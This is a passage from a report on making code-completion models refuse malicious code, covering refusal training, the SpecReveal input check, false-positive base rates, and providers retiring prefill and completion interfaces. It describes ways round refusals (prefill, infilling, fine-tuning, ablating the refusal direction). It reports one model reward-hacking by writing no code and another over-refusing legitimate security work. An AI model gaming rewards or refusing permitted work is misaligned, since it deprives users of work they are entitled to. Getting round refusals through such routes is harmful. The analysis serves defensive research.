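| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 28.36 | 2.08 | 83.11 | 77.39 | 5.57 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.88 | 22.60 | 84.28 | 45.53 | 5.61 |
| Llama 3 8B | 54.46 | 4.82 | 66.74 | 46.64 | 7.87 |

Ordinary refusal training cut Qwen2.5-Coder's harmful answers to 5.41% when the model could use words, but barely helped when it could write only code. This is direct evidence that a model can learn to refuse in conversation without learning to withhold harmful code. The harmless programs accounted for most of the difference.

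A language model judged the answers and agreed with human labels on 87 of 100 sampled answers. The remaining rates of 5% to 8% are therefore uncertain, but an error of that size couldn't produce a drop from 83% to 6%. The researchers also simulated an attacker who knew about the defence and had ten attempts to get around it. The highest rate in that test was 12.64%, up from 7.88% for the same model and benchmark.

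The effect on programming ability varied by model. The average pass rate on two sets of ordinary tasks fell from 68.60% to 66.94% for Qwen2.5-Coder, rose from 49.29% to 51.53% for Qwen2.5, and fell from 53.70% to 46.92% for Llama 3. Ordinary refusal training reduced Llama 3's score slightly more, to 45.15%, so the harmless code probably didn't cause that loss. None of these tasks tested whether the models would still help with legitimate security work.

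The researchers did not test infilling. They used only the requests from *RMCBench*, not its completion or translation tasks. If an editor used the method and the model mistook an honest file for malware, the developer would get unrelated code without explanation and would probably conclude that the tool was broken. This drawback matters less in the researchers' setting.

An empty suggestion would be less confusing. When GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini could write only code, they often did something similar by writing Python's `pass`, a statement that does nothing. The CodeShield researchers consider such a fixed response fragile, because an attacker who controls the output format can rule it out. But in a hosted editor the provider controls the format, so an empty suggestion may be good enough.

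Qi and colleagues' training on refusals that begin partway through an answer aims instead to make the model stop after it has begun to comply. Write x for a harmful request, h₁ to hₖ for the first k tokens of a harmful answer, and r for the refusal. Their loss is

α [−log p(r | x, h₁ … hₖ)] + (1 − α) [−log p(y | x′)],

where x′ is a harmless instruction, y is the original model's own answer to it, and α is 0.2.

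This training protects against answers that someone else has begun, and it also made refusals more consistent. When the researchers sampled answers repeatedly under varied settings, the share of harmful requests that produced a harmful answer fell from 54.9% to 11.3%. This consistency matters for an editor that generates several suggestions at once.

The training always included the request x, and the tests used general harmful requests rather than code. An unfinished file supplies something like the harmful answer h without x. To extend the method to infilling, a developer would need malicious files with gaps, each paired with a safe way to fill or leave the gap, and similar harmless files that the model should complete normally. Qi and colleagues did not try this. Their results show that safety training can affect more than the opening words of a response, but not that it would work between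 two fixed pieces of code.

In *PurpCode*, Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025) trained a model to reason about safety before answering. In the first stage, called rule learning, they gave a model safety rules and hints, had it write out an analysis of each request, and kept only the responses whose final answers passed automatic checks. They fine-tuned on these responses so that the model would recall the rules without being shown them. They then used reinforcement learning to reward answers that were safe, correct and helpful.

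At first, the reward for secure code was high for any answer without flaws, and the models learned that they could always meet this condition by writing no code. Liu and colleagues changed the reward so that secure code earned 1 and a refusal without code earned 0.8. An editor model trained to avoid harmful suggestions could likewise learn to leave too many gaps empty, unless its training also rewarded useful completions.

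PurpCode's 32-billion-parameter model responded safely to 99.2% of requests for help with cyberattacks in one public test, but most of its competitors did about as well, scoring between 96.8% and 99.7%. On a harder set of conversations that university teams had designed to attack an earlier PurpCode model, it was safe 98.2% of the time, compared with 91.8% to 96.4% for the others.

In the controlled experiment with a smaller, 14-billion-parameter model, the share of safe responses on the public test fell from 99.1% before training to 96.2% afterwards. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to randomness in a test on which most models score near the top. On one test of insecure code, the share of secure answers rose from 39.6% to 98.4%. PurpCode is therefore much stronger evidence about insecure code than about refusing to write malware.

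About 21,000 of PurpCode's training prompts resemble completion, in that they supply harmless code that could easily continue into a flaw. They are still instructions to a chat model, however, and they concern insecure code rather than malicious code. The main results contain no infilling test. The format would also be hard to use in an editor, because the model has to write a safety analysis before its answer. An inline suggestion has no room for the analysis, and the developer would have to wait for it.

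### Checks on the input and the output

A check outside the model, such as GitHub's filters on Copilot's suggestions, doesn't depend on how the model behaves when it fills a gap. An input check examines the text sent to the model, and an output check examines the suggestion. In code completion, an output check also needs the surrounding file, because four lines that open a file and write to it could belong to ransomware or to a backup program.

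Chen and colleagues built an input check, SpecReveal, for malicious requests written as technical documents. It has three steps:

1. An auxiliary model restates the request in ordinary language, describing what the finished program would do.
2. A judge model gives the original text a risk score, s₁, and the restatement another, s₂.
3. The software takes the higher score, s = max(s₁, s₂). It rejects the request if s reaches a high threshold, sends it for review if s reaches a lower one, and otherwise lets it through.

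The target is the kind of engineering document that models in the same study almost never refused. The abstract gives a detection rate of 96.88%, which would match 155 of the study's 160 attack prompts. The more detailed results cover 100 attack prompts and 100 harmless requests from the same categories of software. OpenAI's o4-mini was the judge in every row except the last.

| Check | Attacks caught | Harmless requests blocked |
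|---|---|---|
| Original text only | 90 | 12 |
| Restatement only | 88 | 18 |
| Either one may block | 98 | 21 |
| Both must agree | 80 | 9 |
| Marking the request as untrusted data | 94 | 14 |
| Judging the request again with parts removed | 90 | 12 |
| WildGuard, a ready-made safety classifier | 27 | 25 |

Restating the request caught eight more attacks than judging the original text alone, but it also blocked nine more harmless requests. The benefit was larger with a weaker judge. Llama 3 8B caught 15 attacks when it judged only the original text and 40 when it was also given the restatement, and it blocked no harmless requests in either case. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B caught all 100 attacks but blocked 49 harmless requests. The choice of judge affects the result at least as much as the restating step does.

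The detector's false alarms were concentrated in two groups of harmless requests. It blocked 11 of the 12 in a mixed category and 8 of the 13 matched with trojans, which are harmful programs disguised as useful ones. Most of these requests were for network administration, background processes, or programs that restart with the computer. The detector blocked only 2 of the other 75 harmless requests. In separate tests, it blocked 19.2% of 104 harmless requests in ordinary language and 17.3% of 104 harmless technical documents. Requiring both scores to be high reduced these rates to 3.9% and 1.9%.

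Before anyone used SpecReveal for completion, it would need testing on unfinished files and against attackers who adapt to the detector. Chen and colleagues produced all the attack prompts with their own generator and leave adaptive attackers for future work. They tested documents that describe a whole program, but an unfinished file may not reveal its purpose, and a language model may restate that purpose wrongly. *RMCBench* used human reviewers to check its automatic summaries of malicious files.

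Speed is another difficulty, because SpecReveal needs one restatement and two judgments for each request. Chen and colleagues don't report how long these take. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an editor's model produces a suggestion in 0.3 seconds, the restatement takes 0.5 seconds and the two judgments together take 0.2 seconds. If the steps run one after another, the suggestion appears after one second. If the check runs while the model writes, it appears after 0.7 seconds. A chat user would hardly notice this delay, but a programmer may have typed the next few words by then, making the suggestion useless.

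A tool could avoid most of the delay by checking the file in the background and reusing the verdict for later suggestions, because a file's purpose rarely changes from one keystroke to the next. However, the first few suggestions in a new file and any harmful code added since the last check would go unchecked. The tool could also run a small, fast classifier on every suggestion and use the slower check only on files that the classifier flags.

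### What a one per cent error rate means

A low false-positive rate can still block far more honest work than malicious work, because malicious files are rare. Let q be the share of suggestions that belong to malicious files, d the share of those that the check catches, and f the share of honest suggestions that it blocks by mistake. The share of blocked suggestions that are really malicious is

q d / (q d + (1 − q) f).

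Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an editor produces 1,000,000 suggestions a day and 100 of them are for malicious files. A check that catches 95% of malicious suggestions and wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate ones would block 95 malicious suggestions and 9,999 legitimate ones, so fewer than one in a hundred blocked suggestions would be malicious. The table shows how this share changes with the false-positive rate, with the detection rate fixed at 95%.

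| False-positive rate | Honest suggestions blocked | Malicious share of all blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 89,991 | 0.1% |
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 48.7% |

A blocked suggestion is about as likely to be malicious as harmless only at the last rate, one mistake in 10,000. The 9% in the first row is the rate for SpecReveal's stricter setting, which Chen and colleagues measured on harmless requests chosen to resemble malware. The rate on everyday code would probably be much lower, but they didn't measure it.

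Whether 9,999 blocked suggestions is too many depends on the consequences of a block. A programmer who receives 300 suggestions a day would lose about three, which is a small annoyance. A flag would be a poor reason to suspend an account, however, since about 105 harmless suggestions are flagged for every malicious one. A provider can reasonably withhold a suggestion on weak evidence, but it needs much better evidence to accuse a customer.

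Relying on the average also assumes that mistakes fall evenly on everyone, but SpecReveal's mistakes clustered in a few kinds of software. If all the false alarms fell on the 1% of suggestions that go to people writing security or administration tools, those people would lose every suggestion and everyone else would lose none, yet the overall rate would still be 1%. A second check on flagged files would help less than its own error rate suggests, because it would probably make mistakes on the same files.

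### Which ways of calling a model remain

A provider can also stop offering ways to call a model that bypass the conversation. The relevant ones here are raw completion, infilling, and prefill, in which the caller writes the opening of the assistant's answer.

OpenAI has been closing its public completion interface for several years. When it made GPT-4 generally available in 2023, it labelled the interface "legacy" and said it had no plans to release new public models there. It replaced the older completion models with `babbage-002`, `davinci-002` and `gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct`. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a list of models due for retirement, gives a shutdown date of 28 September 2026 for those three and 23 October for the completion versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. A November 2026 version of the list shows no completion models still awaiting shutdown, so OpenAI has probably retired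 them as planned.

OpenAI gives reliability, an easier choice of models and declining use as its reasons for the closure. It mentions safety only in a general remark that it retires older models as it launches safer and more capable ones. The closure may still improve safety, because it removes a public way to use models without a conversation. It may be incomplete, though, because OpenAI says some customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date.

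OpenAI is also ending self-service fine-tuning, and existing customers will be unable to start new training jobs from 6 January 2027. Even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, so this removes another way for customers to do that to a hosted model, though OpenAI doesn't give that as a reason.

Anthropic's history is different because its older interface, though called Text Completions, still took prompts as a dialogue. Anthropic's guide to moving to the newer interface shows a human turn and an assistant turn in the old format, and explains that developers could write the beginning of the assistant's reply in either version. In 2025 Anthropic recommended this practice. Its *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* describes it as a way to skip introductions, enforce a format such as JSON, or keep a character consistent in role-play.

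Newer Claude models don't accept requests that end with a partial assistant reply. Anthropic's current reference says that such a request returns an error on models without support for it. *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a release note from the software company Agno, dates the change to Claude 4.6 and says that it applies wherever customers reach the model, including through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. Anthropic's reference gives no reason for the change.

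Preventing others from beginning a model's reply could plausibly improve safety, because Li and colleagues at Huawei found that open models gave many more harmful answers when someone else began the reply. The benefit for Claude may be small, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 barely changed in the same study. The restriction also caused problems for some developers. Before Agno changed its software, conversations that ended with an assistant turn could fail silently or produce malformed requests.

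When Li and colleagues tested V3.2, DeepSeek offered both infilling and developer-started replies, and harmful answers were far more common through infilling than through ordinary chat. Infilling is fast and accurate, so a company that wants to keep serving code editors has a reason to keep it. Search-and-replace infilling, which works within a normal chat, could let a provider withdraw the infilling interface from the public and still support editors, although it didn't stop every attack in Zhang and colleagues' test.

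Removing these features also doesn't guarantee that the model will have room to refuse. Developers who used prefill to control the format can ask for structured output instead, and the CodeShield results show that a strict output format can create a similar problem. The model has somewhere to decline if the format includes a free-text field, but not if it accepts only code.

### When the user has the weights

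The access limits do not apply to an open model, whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Anyone who downloads the weights can leave out the chat template and system prompt and run the model without filters. A detector such as SpecReveal works with any model, but the person who runs the model decides whether to use it.

Safety training stays in the weights, so it lasts longer than a filter, but users can undo it. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 harmful examples, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps. Training the model to refuse partway through an answer reduced the damage from harmless fine-tuning. It also lowered the rate after harmful fine-tuning in several cases, but the model remained vulnerable. The CodeShield researchers didn't test whether their training survives further fine-tuning.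 Users with the weights can also weaken a model's refusals by removing the refusal direction from its activations.

Many developers release the base model alongside the chat model, and the base model has no refusal training to undo. Training the chat model to stay safe in completion mode would not change the base model, so a developer would have to apply that training to both or release only the chat model.

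Safety training on open models is still useful when the person running the model isn't trying to remove it. Many companies build products on open models, and many customers use the models through hosting services. A model that stays safe when it fills in missing code protects these products and services by default, and the hosting services can add their own checks.

A developer could also leave malicious code out of the pretraining data, so that the model would be less able to write it even if it stopped refusing. Users would find this harder to undo, because they would need to supply the missing data themselves. But much malware consists of ordinary operations that any useful code model must learn, such as listing files, encrypting them and sending data over a network. Filtering would probably remove knowledge of particular techniques but leave the general ability intact.

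### Honest work that looks malicious

These safeguards could hinder security professionals the most. Malware analysts take harmful programs apart to learn how they work and how to detect them, so the file open in their editor may be malware. Penetration testers attack clients' systems with permission and need working attack tools. A check that reads only the code can't distinguish these people from criminals, because the code may be identical and the file usually doesn't show who the user is or whether they have permission.

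Some evidence supports their complaint. Liu and colleagues tested models on 750 harmless requests for code that could look like an attack. Claude Sonnet 4 answered 96.1% appropriately, o4-mini 92.5% and Qwen3 32B 77.5%. When they trained their 14-billion-parameter model with SafeCoder, an older method for teaching models to write secure code, its rate of appropriate answers fell from 90.1% to 26.3%. That model scored well on two tests of secure code, partly because it answered so few requests.

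One reply to the complaint is that better training can reduce these refusals without giving up safety. PurpCode's training included thousands of ordinary security questions and rewarded only appropriate answers to them. The same 14-billion-parameter model then answered 97.9% of the 750 harmless requests, more than it had before training. But these were written requests, in which users can explain their purpose, and a half-finished file often lacks such an explanation. The result also averages over many kinds of security work, and the model may still refuse an analyst who handles live malware every day.

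Providers can also give verified professionals a less restricted model. OpenAI's list of model retirements includes `gpt-5.5-cyber-preview` and recommends replacing it with "the most capable cyber model available to you", which implies that customers have different levels of access. Verifying users fits the problem better than making a filter stricter or looser, because it uses information about the person that the code doesn't contain. But students, independent researchers and people at small firms may find it hard to prove what they do, and someone could steal or share an approved account.

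Professionals who don't want to apply can run an open model on their own machines, which also keeps a client's code private. Criminals can do the same, so a filter on a commercial editor may inconvenience honest experts more than skilled attackers. The extent depends on how much better the hosted models are and how many would-be attackers lack the skill to set up a model themselves. The studies of code completion don't measure either factor.

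A tool can also respond to suspicious code without blocking it. SpecReveal has a middle category that sends uncertain cases for review, but in Chen and colleagues' tests the judge approved or rejected every request. An editor could instead keep completing routine parts of a suspicious file, such as code that reads settings or prints results, and withhold only the lines that do the damage. This would still frustrate a penetration tester, who needs working versions of those lines, but an analyst labelling functions or writing a detector would lose much less.
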